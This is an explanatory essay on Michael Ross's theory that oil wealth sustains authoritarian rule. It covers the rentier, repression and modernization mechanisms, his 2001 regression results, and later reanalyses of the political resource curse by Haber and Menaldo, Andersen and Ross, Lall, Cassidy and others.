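# Michael Ross on Oil and Democracy: The Rentier, Repression and Modernization Effects, and Their Use in Arguments about AI

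## How could oil wealth keep a government authoritarian?

The political resource curse is the claim that oil or mineral wealth makes a country less democratic, or makes an autocracy more durable. Specialists on the Middle East had made similar arguments since the 1970s, mostly about one country at a time. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross brought their arguments together, named three ways oil might have this effect, and tested them on data from 113 countries.

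Countries tend to become more democratic as they grow richer, but many oil states have grown rich without doing so. In 1995 Kuwait's fuel exports were worth 46 percent of its economy and Saudi Arabia's 34 percent, and ruling families governed both countries. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Ross quotes, remarked that if wealth by itself produced democracy, "Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies." In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a later review of the field, Ross (2013) looked at every country that was authoritarian in 1960 or when it later became independent. Spain, Portugal, Turkey and the Dominican Republic, which became democratic early, had little or no oil. No country with a high income from oil and gas made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2006. Most of the oil and gas producers that failed to do so are in the Middle East and North Africa,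 so religion or colonial history might explain the pattern just as well, but they also include Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia.

### Rents and rentier states

In economics, a rent is income well above the cost of producing a good. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the owner of the well collects about $60 in rent. Adam Smith observed that wages and profits help set a price, whereas rent results from it. When the price of oil goes up, the owner earns more without doing anything more.

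A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its own population. Lenin used the term for European powers that lived on interest from foreign loans. Its present meaning comes from Hussein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran, which by Ross's account applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. The Egyptian economist and banker Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), a chapter of a book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. He required that rents dominate the economy and come from abroad, that only a few people produce them while the majority distribute or spend them, and that the government be the main recipient. He stressed that the rents come from abroad. A landlord's rent at home is a transfer from someone who produces something, so it depends on a working economy, while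 rent from abroad can support a country that produces very little else. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil brought in more than 90 percent of government revenue and employed 2 to 3 percent of the labor force.

Writers on rentier states have argued that resource wealth hinders democracy, and also that it slows economic growth and leaves people poorer than they would otherwise have been. Many economists use "resource curse" to mean the second claim. Ross's three mechanisms concern the first, and a country can fit one claim without the other. For example, Jill Crystal (1990), in *State formation and oil*, described how oil gave the people of Kuwait and Qatar new welfare systems and far better material lives while the old monarchical institutions stayed in place.

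### The rentier effect

In Ross's first mechanism, the rentier effect, a government uses resource money to relieve pressure for accountability. He divided it into a taxation effect, a spending effect and a group formation effect, because the case studies he drew on often mixed them up.

The taxation effect is the best known. A government with enough oil revenue taxes its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay no tax are less likely to demand a say in how the government spends. The reasoning comes from historians of early modern England and France, who argued that demands for representation arose when monarchs tried to raise taxes. *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986), an article from the Middle East research group MERIP, notes that collecting taxes takes rules, officials and some agreement, "even grudging," about how much people should pay. A ruler who receives checks from oil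 companies needs none of these. Ross's main case is Crystal's work on Kuwait and Qatar, where the discovery of oil made rulers less accountable to merchant families, who had once pressed their claims on the state more effectively than anyone else. Crystal describes a tacit deal in which the merchants gave up formal power in return for wealth, so the money rulers handed out seems to have mattered at least as much as the taxes they no longer needed.

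The Middle East specialist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes at length, did not accept the tax argument. He agreed that predatory taxes in the region had set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but found "no translation of tax burden into pressures for democratization." If taxes never produced a demand for representation in the Middle East, their absence cannot explain why the demand is missing there.

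The Western half of the story is also disputed. Deborah Boucoyannis (2013), in *Taxation and the Coercive Origins of Consent and Representation*, points out that the American colonists overthrew the British government rather than winning representation by bargaining over taxes. Kato and Tanaka (2019), however, found evidence for the link in recent decades. They used a statistical technique to make countries that introduced a value added tax comparable with others, and concluded that riots and other collective action can lead to democratization once such a tax has made the tax burden a political issue. This partly answers Waterbury by showing a route from revolt to reform, though not one he saw in the Middle East. Wilson Prichard, in a book on taxation in developing countries, describes tax bargaining as highly varied, often slow and dependent on context. The evidence suggests that taxes sometimes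 lead to demands for representation, and that a ruler who can do without them avoids a risk of uncertain size.

All authoritarian governments buy support, but oil gives them bigger budgets and fewer constraints on spending them. This spending effect does not depend on a theory of taxes. In Mexico, one of Ross's cases, the oil boom of the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule and may have prolonged it. Beblawi describes this kind of spending in Kuwait. In the early 1950s the ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, wanted the leading families to have a stake in the new state, so his government bought their land at prices that bore little relation to market value. Ordinary citizens could expect a government job, and many thought their main duty was to be in the office during working hours. When Kuwait's speculative stock market, the Souk al-Manakh, crashed in 1982, the government compensated "small"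 investors, including people owed as much as $6.75 million.

The group formation effect occurs when a government uses oil money to keep social groups from forming, or to make them dependent on it, so that nobody is left to organize a demand for political rights. Barrington Moore had argued that an independent business class helped bring democracy to England and France, and Robert Putnam that civic associations make government more democratic. For the case of Iran, Ross relies on Hootan Shambayati's *The rentier state, interest groups, and the paradox of autonomy* (1994), which compares the country with Turkey. Both countries were unstable in the late 1970s. The Turkish state depended on taxes, and economic interest groups competed and made demands on it. In Iran, where the Shah's government depended on oil, opposition formed around culture and morality instead, and the Shah fell in 1979.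 The case suggests that oil money can weaken the kind of opposition that bargains with a government over economic policy, but leave other kinds intact.

Scholars also disagree about whether governments do this on purpose. Ruth First saw no consistent policy in Libya against a local business class, which failed to grow because the state's ventures and its ties to foreign capital left it little room. Kiren Aziz Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and replaced them with compliant ones. The effect on democracy could be much the same either way.

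### The repression effect

Ross's second mechanism is repression. People in oil states may want democracy as much as people anywhere else and still not get it, because the government can afford to stop them. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s let the government build up its armed forces and train a special presidential guard. Theda Skocpol noted that the Shah spent much of Iran's oil wealth on the military.

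Ross gave two reasons why resource wealth might lead to larger armed forces. The simpler one is that an authoritarian government will arm itself against its own people if it can. The second is that oil and minerals often lie in one part of a country, and if an ethnic or religious minority lives there, national and local leaders may fight over who owns the revenue. The government then builds up its army to hold the region. Ross listed Nigeria, Indonesia, Angola and Burma among the countries where this might happen. Later research on civil war makes the link between the location of resources and conflict more believable. In his 2013 review, Ross reported that oil is more likely to spark conflict when it lies on land, in regions that are poor by national standards and home to marginalized ethnic groups, while offshore oil has no robust link with conflict. However, those studies measured war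 rather than democracy. For the second reason to explain authoritarian rule, the conflict, or the army raised to deal with it, must also hold back democratic politics in the country as a whole.

### The modernization effect

The third mechanism comes from modernization theory, which holds that economic growth leads to democracy indirectly, by changing how people live and work. Ross followed Inglehart's version, which focuses on two changes. Rising education makes the public better able to organize and communicate. Occupational specialization moves people first into industry and then into services, where they get used to thinking for themselves on the job and gain skills that give them bargaining power against elites. Modernization theorists had not written about oil specifically, but Ross inferred that if a country grows rich without these changes, its wealth should not bring democracy.

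Oil can make a country rich in this way because the industry employs so few people. The argument is stronger for jobs than for schooling, because a government with oil money can pay for schools, and Beblawi noted that the Gulf states provided education free or nearly free. On jobs, he observed that foreigners, who had no political rights, made up the core of the productive workforce in the Gulf. Much of whatever bargaining power comes with specialized work therefore went to people who could not use it to demand a vote.

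Unlike the other two mechanisms, the modernization effect works through society rather than the state, so it doesn't require officials to buy off or arrest anyone. Suppose a foreign company owned the wells and kept almost all the profit, as was common before the nationalizations of the 1970s. The government would have little to spend on patronage or police, so the rentier and repression effects should be weak. The modernization effect could still operate, because the economy would depend on a product that hardly any of the country's people help to make.

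### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms help an authoritarian government last, but they should produce different evidence. If the rentier effect is at work, people in oil states demand less of their rulers, and they should start demanding more when the money runs short. Jordan, which relied on foreign aid and on wages its citizens sent home from abroad, may be an example. One of the case studies Ross cites found that pressure for representation grew there when both fell in the 1980s. If the repression effect is at work, people should want democracy as much as they would without oil, and the government should spend unusually large amounts on soldiers and police. If the modernization effect is at work, the country should have fewer industrial and service workers than is usual for its income, and a year or two of low oil prices would not change this much.

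Ross regarded the three effects as largely complementary. A government can pay off merchants and jail opponents it cannot buy off, in a country where few workers have much bargaining power to begin with. The effects are therefore hard to separate in any single case, because a quiet population looks the same from the outside whether it is contented, frightened or badly organized.

### Why farm exports should be different

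Ross argued that Beblawi's definition of a rentier state covers many exporters of copper, diamonds and other minerals, as well as oil exporters. Minerals tend to generate rents, governments capture much of the money through taxes and state-owned companies, and mining employs relatively few people. Crops, by contrast, usually earn little more than they cost to grow, the export income goes mostly to private hands, and farming needs far more workers to produce the same value of exports.

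The contrast helps distinguish Ross's theory from dependency theory, which held that selling raw materials of any kind to industrialized countries constrains poor states politically. Under dependency theory, coffee and cotton should do the same harm as oil, while under Ross's theory they should not.

### How researchers test a claim like this

The Middle East alone cannot settle the matter. Virtually all of its oil-rich governments have been authoritarian since independence, and most of these countries also share a religion and much of their history, so there is no way to tell which of these things is responsible. Ross therefore compared many countries over many years with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding further factors constant. In simplified form, his equation was:

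regime score (this year) = a + b × oil (five years earlier) + c × other factors (five years earlier) + whatever is left unexplained

The regime score runs from 0 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. The other factors include income per person and the Muslim share of the population. If b is negative, countries with more oil tend to score lower than otherwise similar countries. The five-year gap gives some assurance that oil affects the regime rather than the reverse.

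Researchers can't ensure that the countries they compare are "otherwise alike", because they can hold constant only what they have measured. Countries also differ in ways that no data set captures, such as how a state was founded or which families have always run it. Country fixed effects address some of these differences by replacing the single starting value a with a separate one for each country. This removes every lasting difference between countries, measured or not. Each country is then compared only with itself over time, so the test is whether its democracy score falls when its own oil income rises. The fact that Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Portugal no longer counts as evidence. Anything else that changes in the same years, such as a war or a new ruler, can still distort the result.

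However, this approach can miss oil's effect if oil prevents political change. Suppose an autocracy scores 0 both before and after an oil boom. Taken by itself, that history pulls the estimate of b toward zero, even though the claim may be that oil kept the score at 0. Researchers can recover part of the lost evidence by also accounting for what happened elsewhere in the same years. If other autocracies opened up during the 1990s and those with growing oil income did not, the lack of change becomes informative.

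## What did Ross's 2001 study find?

Ross found that among countries with similar income, religion and political history, those that depended more on oil exports tended to have lower democracy scores five years later. He found the same pattern for exports of other minerals, but not for farm exports. His evidence for the rentier, repression and modernization effects was much weaker. He reported in a footnote that the link between oil and democracy lost its statistical significance when he included country fixed effects.

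### The data and the equation

The data cover 1971 to 1997. Ross wanted to include every sovereign state with more than 100,000 people, which would have given him 158 states and 3,752 observations, each for one country in one year. Many figures were missing, so his main results use 2,183 observations from 113 states.

He took the regime score from Polity98, a data set in which Ted Gurr and Keith Jaggers rated each country for democracy and, separately, for autocracy. The ratings depend on such things as whether the chief executive wins office in competitive elections and has to answer to anyone else. Ross subtracted the autocracy rating from the democracy rating and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 10. The full version of his equation, in which i stands for a country and t for a year, is:

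Regime(i, t) = a + b₁ Oil(i, t−5) + b₂ Minerals(i, t−5) + b₃ Log income(i, t−5) + b₄ Islam(i) + b₅ OECD(i) + b₆ Regime(i, t−5) + a separate amount for each year

| Term | What it measures | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Exports of oil, gas and coal, as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP) | −0.0346 |
| Minerals | Exports of other ores and metals, as a percentage of GDP | −0.0459 |
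| Log income | Natural logarithm of income per person | +0.922 |
| Islam | Muslim percentage of the population in 1970 | −0.018 |
| OECD | 1 for 23 long-standing members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich Western countries, and 0 for all others | +1.47 |
| Earlier regime | The country's own regime score five years before | +0.253 |

The controls account for other explanations of the pattern. Many oil exporters have large Muslim populations and most lie outside the OECD, so without these two terms the estimated effect of oil might include the effects of religion or of being non-Western. The earlier regime score is a proxy for whatever in a country's history made it democratic or autocratic to begin with. The yearly amounts account for events that affected many countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. Income enters as a logarithm, so doubling it adds about 0.64 points to the score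 whether the country starts out poor or rich.

### How large was the effect?

An extra percentage point of GDP from oil exports lowers the expected score by 0.0346 points. Countries vary widely in their dependence on oil exports. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, was 14.1 percentage points, and a rise of that size lowers the expected score by 0.49 points. Ross estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in the 1990s, at about 45 percent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower from oil alone. The same dependence on other minerals would lower the score by 2.1 points, although even Botswana, the most mineral-dependent country on his list, reached only 35 percent. Both estimates were statistically significant at the 0.001 level, meaning that if there were no relationship, estimates this far from zero would come up less than once in a thousand tries.

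Oil also makes a country richer, which raises its expected score. Ross worked out the net effect for an imaginary country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 each, the average in his sample, and no oil exports. Prospectors then find a field that yields $10 billion of oil a year, all of it for export. He gives only the result, but his coefficients reproduce it:

- The economy grows from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil makes up 22.5 percent of it. Multiplying 22.5 by −0.0346 gives −0.78.
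- Income per person rises from $1,720 to $2,220. Its logarithm goes up by 0.255, and multiplying that by 0.922 gives +0.24.
- The net change after five years is −0.54 points.

For a country that starts at $800 a person, about the level of Chad or Yemen, Ross gives a loss of 0.93 points. For one at $8,000, about the level of Mexico or Malaysia, he gives 0.16. (The published coefficients produce 0.88 and 0.15, which makes no difference to the argument.)

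Ross concluded that oil harms democracy more in poor countries than in rich ones, which is consistent with Norway and Britain staying democratic after finding a great deal of oil. However, he did not estimate the effect separately for rich and poor countries. The difference follows from his equation, which applies a single coefficient to oil's share of GDP. If $10 billion of oil makes up 38 percent of a poor country's GDP and 6 percent of a rich country's, the equation will always give the poor country a bigger loss of democracy.

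### Farm exports, small states and the Middle East

If rents are what harms democracy, agricultural exports should not harm it. Ross added food exports to the equation, then other agricultural exports. Both had positive coefficients, though only the one for food was statistically significant, while the coefficients for oil and minerals stayed negative. These results count against dependency theory.

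He also checked whether tiny oil-rich monarchies such as Brunei and Qatar were producing the result. Adding a term for countries with more than a million people left the oil coefficient almost unchanged, at −0.0333. Shortening the lag from five years to one shrank it to −0.0078, mostly because it then measured one year's loss in regime score instead of five. Regime scores change little from year to year, so each year's loss mostly carries over, and five years of losses add up to about 0.032 for each percentage point of oil, close to the main estimate.

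Controlling for the Middle East made more difference. When Ross added terms for the Middle East and for sub-Saharan Africa, the oil coefficient shrank by 40 percent, to −0.0209. When he replaced the Middle East with the Arabian Peninsula alone, it shrank by 60 percent, to −0.0138, and was significant only at the 0.05 level. On that estimate, oil dependence at Nigeria's level lowers a country's democracy score by about 0.6 points rather than 1.5, while being on the peninsula lowers it by 3.74. Oil and the peninsula overlap so heavily that a regression can't separate their effects with much confidence. The result still supports Ross's claim that oil matters outside the region, but the smaller estimate is probably the better guide to the size of the effect.

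### Testing the mechanisms

Ross looked for the mechanisms by adding measures of them to the equation. For example, adding a measure of taxation makes it possible to compare countries that tax equally. If oil weakens democracy partly by letting governments collect less tax, this comparison should remove that part of oil's effect and move the oil coefficient closer to zero.

The added measures were missing for some countries, mostly poorer and less democratic ones. Ross therefore reran the original equation on the remaining observations and used the result as his baseline. With taxes in the equation, the oil coefficient was −0.0223, 36 percent smaller than in the full sample, but more than half of that drop came from losing observations rather than from adding taxes.

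Taxes gave the strongest result. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits had higher regime scores, and adding this measure cut the oil coefficient by 17 percent. But the measure left out customs duties, so a poor government that relied on import taxes could score as low as one that relied on oil. The tax effect also faded when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one. He concluded that people respond to tax increases "right away or not at all." This fits poorly with the rentier argument about the Gulf, where low taxes are supposed to have kept people quiet for decades.

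Ross measured the spending effect using government consumption, which covers public wages and purchases. Higher consumption was associated with lower regime scores, about as strongly after three years as after one. Adding it to the regression reduced the oil coefficient by 7 percent. Ross doubted that causation ran the other way, because democratic governments tend to spend more on social programs than authoritarian ones. But government consumption includes military spending, so this test can't separate buying support from paying for repression.

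Ross lacked good data on independent associations, so he tested the group formation effect using the government's share of the economy, reasoning that a large government leaves less room for such groups. Countries with larger governments tended to have lower democracy scores, but controlling for government size did not change the oil coefficient. Ross counted this as consistent with the rentier effect, although it provides no evidence that oil itself reduces democracy by limiting independent groups.

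The tests of the repression effect gave mixed results. Oil exporters spent a larger share of national income on their armed forces, and adding military spending to the regression cut the oil coefficient by 6 percent, though military spending was only marginally significant. But they did not have more soldiers relative to their labor force, and adding the number of soldiers made the oil coefficient 7 percent larger. Countries that exported other minerals spent less on their armed forces. The military data cover only 1985 to 1995, which includes much of the Iran–Iraq War and all of the Gulf War, so some of the spending by oil states was probably aimed at their neighbors rather than their citizens.

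Ross then asked whether ethnic conflict explained the large military budgets. He concluded that it did not, because a rating of ethnic tension had no significant link with the regime score. This doesn't settle the question, since he didn't test whether ethnic tension predicted military spending.

Ross tested the modernization effect with eleven indicators. Seven did not support it. Secondary schooling for men and for women, college enrollment, life expectancy, urbanization and televisions had no significant link with democracy, and telephones had a negative one. The other four were the shares of men and women working in industry and in services. Ross wrote that all four had a positive link with democracy, but the coefficient for women in services is negative in his table (−0.0185). The minus sign may be a misprint. The same table also has an income coefficient of 3.8 that is not marked as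 significant, although its standard error of 0.344 would make it highly significant.

A bigger problem is that oil itself was not significant in these samples of only 75 or 76 countries, so there was no clear oil effect for jobs to explain. Oil exporters did have fewer men in industry than other countries, as the theory predicts, but more women. Ross suggested that oil governments might pay for schools and clinics while their economies still draw few people into industry and services. That would explain why he found nothing for schooling, but he did not test the idea.

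### How much does a falling coefficient prove?

Even taken at face value, these tests leave most of the oil effect unexplained. Taxes account for at most 17 percent of it. The other percentages can't be added to that figure because they come from different samples and the measures overlap.

Later work on statistical methods gives reasons to doubt even the 17 percent. In *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) warned that researchers may get biased estimates when they add a variable on the causal path and check whether the original effect disappears. This bias comes from unmeasured factors that affect both the added variable and the outcome, as Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) explain in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*.

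Suppose that competent officials make a country better at collecting taxes and also more likely to be democratic. An oil state that taxes as heavily as a country without oil, despite not needing the money, probably has unusually competent officials. An equation that compares the two countries then understates the harm from oil, because the oil state's competent officials offset some of it. The oil coefficient shrinks even if taxes have no effect on democracy, just as it would if the taxation effect were real.

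His finding that oil exporters spend more on their armed forces has a different weakness. In *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), Blackwell, Ma and Opacic prove that a cause's average effect on a supposed mechanism can neither establish the mechanism nor rule it out without further assumptions. Oil might raise military spending mainly in countries where the army faces a foreign enemy and does little to keep the rulers in power. Ross found no link between oil and the number of soldiers, but oil might increase the number in some countries and reduce it in others. The null result rules out the mechanism only if oil never has these opposite effects.

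Ross called his comparison of coefficients "at least a crude test" and the results "suggestive, not conclusive." In a 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, he still described the cross-national support for the rentier mechanism as "somewhat fragile," perhaps because of inaccurate and missing data.

### Is oil dependence a good measure?

The main finding also has problems. Ross measured oil dependence, meaning oil exports as a share of the economy, which can rise even when oil exports don't. The imaginary country above has $10 billion of oil exports and $34.4 billion of other output. If bad government halves the other output, the country's oil dependence rises from 22.5 to 37 percent of GDP.

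In a later article on oil, diamonds and civil war, Ross regretted using this measure. He noted that weak rule of law might drive away investment in manufacturing, making a country look more dependent on its resources, while also making civil war more likely. Weak rule of law could plausibly make a country less democratic as well. A five-year gap between oil and the regime score does not solve this problem if the rule of law stays weak throughout. In his 2015 review, Ross added that the measure is also distorted because poor countries export more of their oil when they can't afford to burn it at home.

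### What happened under country fixed effects?

Ross tried adding country fixed effects, which would remove the influence of weak rule of law if it stayed equally weak throughout. He reported in a footnote that only income and the earlier regime score remained significant. Oil and minerals lost significance, as did the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. The results for the last two are uninformative because those variables never change within a country in his data, but the result for oil matters because oil exports do change.

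In the same footnote, Ross reports a Hausman test, which compares fixed-effects estimates with those from a model that treats lasting differences between countries as unrelated to the explanatory variables. The two sets of estimates differed sharply, which researchers usually take as a reason to trust the fixed-effects version. Yet in the main text Ross called the link between oil and authoritarian rule "both valid and statistically robust."

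The footnote gives no coefficients, so readers can't tell whether the estimated effect of oil shrank toward zero or stayed the same size with a wider margin of error. It might have shrunk because lasting features of oil states explain both their oil dependence and their politics. But if oil mainly kept autocracies from changing, this method could have missed its effect. Ross's 2001 evidence comes mainly from differences between countries. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later challenged the finding by following countries over time.

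## Have later studies confirmed the finding?

Later research supports a narrower claim than the one Ross made in 2001. Since about 1980, authoritarian countries with a lot of oil have been less likely than others to become democratic. Researchers find little sign of this pattern in earlier decades, and they disagree about how far it extends beyond the Persian Gulf monarchies.

### Following countries over two centuries

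The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that earlier studies mostly compared countries over short periods, and so could not rule out that unmeasured differences between the countries explained the result. Causation may also run from a country's politics to its oil. Ross's footnote on country fixed effects had already suggested that the first problem was serious.

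Haber and Menaldo assembled data from 1800 to 2006 to follow each country over time. In their main model, they used oil abundance, the value of the oil a country produces per person, instead of Ross's measure of oil dependence. Ross has since switched to measuring abundance too.

They first plotted resource income against democracy scores for 53 countries that relied heavily on oil or minerals. By their reading, more resource income went with less democracy in only eight of them. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. They then estimated a model covering 163 countries. In simplified form:

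change in democracy score (this year) = b × oil income per person (last year) + other factors + a separate amount for each country + a separate amount for each year

The estimate of b was +0.055, with scores running from 0 to 100 and oil income measured in thousands of dollars. An extra $1,000 of oil income per person was therefore associated with a gain of about a twentieth of a point a year. This association was very small but statistically significant, and opposite in sign to what Ross's theory predicts.

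### What changed in the 1970s?

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran this model on the same data and came to a different conclusion. They pointed out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. Mexico, in 1918, was the first country to produce $100 of oil per person in a year (in 2007 dollars). By 1949 only four countries did, compared with 49 in 2006. When Andersen and Ross split the record into periods, they found a gap only in the last one.

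| Period | Yearly chance of a democratic transition, countries below $100 of oil per person | Yearly chance, countries above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Oil producers became democratic at about the same rate after 1980 as before, while the rate in other countries more than doubled. Oil therefore seems to have kept some governments from joining a worldwide trend toward democracy. If the threshold for counting as an oil producer is set at $500 per person, other countries became democratic at almost five times the rate of oil producers after 1980.

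Andersen and Ross then let b take a different value after 1980, and it went from +0.048 before to −0.099 afterward. The change was statistically significant, but the −0.099 on its own was not. The negative effect became larger and significant when they placed the break in 1982 or later. In a related model that looked five years ahead, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered the democracy score by one point out of 100 if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Andersen and Ross think all these figures are too small, because the models average autocracies together with democracies, where other studies had found no effect on average.

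They also criticized the 53 country graphs for having no control group. The oil states in that set became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries became even more democratic. This objection to the graphs is fair, but it is weaker against the model of 163 countries, which included countries without oil and allowed for worldwide trends.

Andersen and Ross argue that oil started to matter around 1980 because the money from it had moved from foreign companies to governments. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies, nicknamed the Seven Sisters, took most of the rent from oil in non-Western countries. They controlled the wells, shipping and marketing, and could shift profits abroad through the prices their subsidiaries charged one another. Almost every oil exporter in the developing world then seized the companies' assets, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976.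 Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

The timing fits the view that nationalization was responsible, but other things happened in the same years. Oil prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, which would have enriched governments even under the old contracts. Many autocracies elsewhere became more democratic in the 1980s and 1990s, creating a trend that oil could hold back. Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove nationalization was the cause. Comparing countries by the date they nationalized might help, but they decided against it because governments often took five or ten years to gain control.

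### Missing countries

Authoritarian governments publish fewer statistics than democratic ones. Researchers usually drop any observation with a missing figure, so the countries that remain are more democratic than the full set. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall (2017) reran several well-known studies using multiple imputation. This method fills each gap several times with values predicted from the rest of the data, analyzes each completed version, and combines the results so that the final margin of error includes the uncertainty in the predicted values.

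In Ross's 2001 data, 40 percent of the oil figures were missing, and 42 of 157 countries dropped out entirely. Autocracies with little or no oil, which count against his theory, were especially likely to be absent. After Lall imputed the missing values, the oil coefficient shrank to about a fifth of its original size, and it lost statistical significance with controls for region. Some of this drop may come from a change in how income was measured. Lall's table gives income a coefficient and a standard error of 0.000, where Ross's coefficient was about 0.9. This suggests that Lall's model used income in dollars instead of its logarithm, which could also change the oil estimate.

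Haber and Menaldo's data had the opposite gap. The missing cases included 33 oil-producing autocracies, among them every major producer that has never democratized. When the missing cases were restored, Haber and Menaldo's positive estimate became negative and statistically insignificant, while the post-1980 shift that Andersen and Ross had found grew by more than a third. That shift therefore doesn't seem to result from which governments publish statistics, but it is still unclear whether oil causes it.

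### Is oil the cause?

Oil abundance is a better measure than oil dependence, but politics also affects it. Where a likely oil deposit straddles a border, companies drill 95 percent more exploratory wells on the side with better institutions, according to research cited in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy 2019). If well-run countries find more of their oil, a simple comparison of oil-rich and oil-poor countries will understate the harm oil does.

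One way to avoid this problem is to use an instrumental variable, something that changes a country's oil income but affects its politics only through that income. Kristopher Ramsay used natural disasters in other parts of the world, which push up the oil price. He found that oil income lowered democracy scores, and the result held when Lall imputed the missing data. Haber and Menaldo doubted the method because the biggest exporters adjust their output to steady prices, so the estimate may partly reflect other peculiarities of those countries.

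Cassidy used geology to predict each country's oil production for 1966 to 2008, then compared the democracy scores of countries with different predicted production. Oil forms in sedimentary basins, low areas of the earth's crust that filled with sediment over millions of years, and no government can add to them. Cassidy based the predictions on each country's basins, allowing for land area, mountains, soil, coastline and climate. The best predictor of oil production was the area of basins that formed where two continental plates collide.

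An increase of one standard deviation in oil per person (about 70 times as much) lowered a country's 2008 democracy score by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised income per person by roughly a third, with no significant damage to the rest of the economy. These estimates support the political resource curse, the claim that oil weakens democracy, but count against the separate claim that oil makes countries poorer.

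However, this type of basin is common in the Middle East, and when Cassidy controlled for the Muslim share of the population in 1950, the effect on democracy shrank and lost statistical significance. Cassidy also checked whether basins predicted democracy before oil was important, which would suggest that something other than oil explained the link. They predicted it only from 1940 on. Only three countries were significant producers in 1940, so it is hard to see how oil could explain a worldwide difference so early. The date also fits poorly with Andersen and Ross's finding that the curse began four decades later.

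If rising oil income helps autocrats stay in power, they should be more likely to lose it when oil income falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, examined 36 countries whose production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. They tracked each country's score on a democracy index from ten years before the peak to 20 years after it, relative to the average trend among the 36. Scores were flat before the peak, began to rise soon afterward, and had gained an average of about 9 percentage points after 15 years. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points for those that peaked earlier, though the latter was not statistically significant.

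The flat line before the peak is useful evidence because a political opening already under way would have appeared there. Andersen and colleagues also dropped 13 countries where a coup, war or other upheaval fell close to the peak, and the result held. I am less confident in it because some of the largest gains came from Hungary, where communist rule collapsed in 1989, and the United States, where oil revenue has never paid for much of the national government. When they compared the post-1980 group with countries that had no oil, they found that the oil states stopped falling further behind but did not clearly catch up.

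### Where does the curse apply?

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), attribute the link between oil and autocracy mainly to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that the small principalities on its eastern shore create survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. If oil helped a tiny monarchy become or remain an independent state, it appears in the data as a rich autocracy, while a similar monarchy without oil that was absorbed by a larger neighbor is left out. When Smith and Waldner corrected for this bias, they found no evidence of a resource curse.

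Some results rely heavily on the Gulf states. One of Andersen and Ross's comparisons followed the eleven countries with more than $500 of oil per person in 1970, and six of them were Gulf monarchies. The post-peak study depends less on these states. Andersen and colleagues got nearly the same result after removing Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman along with six other countries that had very high or very low democracy scores.

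Smith and Waldner also describe large differences between regions since the early 1980s. Latin American oil producers became democratic, most African ones made some progress before stalling, and Southeast Asian ones split between democracies and lasting dictatorships. They attribute these differences to each regime's institutions and the groups that support it, and suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies survive. Ross's later results partly agree with theirs on Latin America. Some models in his 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, include a separate term for the region, and the estimated effect changes sign there, so that more oil income goes with a greater chance of democratization.

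Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not harm. When companies found oil off its coast in 1969, it was already a stable democracy whose parliament and courts could hold the government to account. Across countries, Cassidy found that oil reduced democracy and tax revenue mainly where institutions placed few limits on the head of government between 1950 and 1965. Cassidy treats this as suggestive, because countries with strong institutions in 1950 differed in other ways too.

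In *The Oil Curse*, Ross found that oil income made democracies more likely to fail. He argued that the danger was greatest in poor democracies, where institutions are weaker and voters are easier to buy off, but the evidence for this difference between poor and rich democracies is thin. In Lall's reanalysis, the estimated effect is about the same size for countries above and below $5,000 of income per person (0.129 and 0.113). It is statistically significant only in the poorer group because the estimate for the richer group is much less precise.

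### What happened to the three mechanisms?

The rentier effect has gained the most support. In Cassidy's study, a one standard deviation rise in oil production cut other tax revenue as a share of the economy by about half, and this result held after controlling for religion. That shows oil lets governments tax less, but not that lower taxes reduce public opposition. The post-peak study comes closer to showing that link. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10 percent of GDP, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Pro-democracy protests grew for six or seven years and elections became more competitive. This is what the rentier effect predicts when government revenue falls, but the study did not establish whether people were reacting to higher taxes, lower spending or a weaker economy.

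The spending effect also depends on a choice by the ruler. Theorists of the rentier state expect oil governments to pacify their people with generous welfare. Other theorists expect neglect, since a ruler who gets rich from oil does not need a healthy or productive population. Eibl and Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that both happen. Oman built a welfare state with its oil money and Equatorial Guinea did not. Both countries have remained authoritarian, so buying off the general public cannot be the only way oil keeps a government in power.

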